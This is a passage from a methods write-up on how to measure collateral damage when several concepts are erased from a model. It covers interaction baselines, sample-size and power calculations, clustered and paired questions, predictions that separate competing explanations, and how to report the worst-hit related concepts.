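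Easy questions cause the opposite error. Suppose the correct answer starts 4 units ahead of the best wrong answer and each removal reduces that lead by 0.5. No single removal changes the answer, so the baseline is zero. After nine removals the answer is wrong, and the whole loss counts as interaction, although the damage to the lead was additive. The tester should therefore also calculate the interaction on the lead itself, measured as a difference in log probability, because an interaction that appears only in accuracy may result from the accuracy scale.

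The baseline requires 1,000 single removals for each method. For comparison, Su and colleagues made 100 for each combination of model and method, and the edited models took up about 1.5 terabytes per combination. A tester can save space by deleting each model after scoring it.

### How many questions the test needs

To detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

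n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent questions or images. For 90% and 87%, this is 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770. With the roughly 200 images per type of prompt that Wang and colleagues generated for each target, such a test could reliably detect only a fall from 90% to 80%.

Asking the same questions before and after the edit reduces the number of questions needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the change on each question, because some questions are hard for both models. If the edit spoils 5% of the answers and corrects 2%, detecting the same 3-point fall takes only about 600 questions. For image generators, the equivalent is to reuse prompts and random seeds, as Wang and colleagues did.

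Repeated questions about one concept have the opposite effect, because they tend to succeed or fail together. With m questions per concept and a correlation r between their results,

effective number = total questions / [1 + (m − 1)r]

At r = 0.1, 2,000 questions spread over 100 concepts are worth about 690 independent ones, which is just enough for the paired test. If they covered only ten concepts, they would be worth about 96. Adding more questions about the same 100 concepts can never raise the effective number above 1,000.

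The correction can be large. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. Paraphrases cause the same problem, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates the error by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. In this experiment, the tester would resample whole concepts.

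The additive baseline is much noisier than a single score because it sums many small differences. Suppose each single removal changes 2% of the answers. With 690 effective questions, the standard error is about 0.5 points for one removal, 1.7 for the sum of ten and 5.4 for the sum of a hundred. The errors for the sums are larger if the same fragile questions change every time. This design could therefore detect an interaction of 5 or 6 points at N = 10, but at N = 100 the interaction would have to be at least 15 points. The ten lists of each kind show whether the result holds for other targets.

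### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for edits of equal erasure strength.

| Source of damage | Expected result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representations | Every method harms close siblings. Joint and sequential removal do similar damage. | One method leaves unprotected siblings intact after 100 clustered removals. |
| Interference between removals | Sequential removal does more damage than joint removal and the baseline. The excess grows with N, and order matters. | The interaction stays near zero, and changing the order matters no more than repeating a run. |
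| Faulty methods | Losses differ widely between methods, and the best method does little damage even at N = 100. | Methods built to protect other concepts lose about as much as the rest. |

The gap in collateral damage between joint and sequential removal is a better test of shared representations against interference than whether damage levels off as more concepts are removed. Either explanation can produce levelling off, so observing it would not distinguish them.

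All three explanations could be partly right, and the design can help separate their contributions. The smallest loss that any method achieves at a given N is an upper limit on the unavoidable damage, since a future method might do better. If another method loses more than that, a better method could have prevented the difference. For each method, the extra loss from sequential removal estimates the damage caused by handling requests one at a time.

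### The worst-hit neighbours

If five of the 100 siblings lose 60 points each and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 3 points, the same as if every sibling had lost 3. A developer would probably treat these cases differently, so reports should give the average loss for the ten worst-hit concepts in each band as well as the overall average.

Using the same test scores to pick the worst-hit concepts and to measure their loss exaggerates the loss. With 20 questions per concept and a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest score among 100 undamaged concepts would typically be about 70% by chance. The tester can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the worst-hit concepts and the other half to measure their loss.

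Identifying which particular concepts were damaged also requires correcting for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied such a correction to nine language models ranked by their scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. A claim that one sibling out of 100 was damaged, based on 20 questions, needs a much larger gap or a second test.
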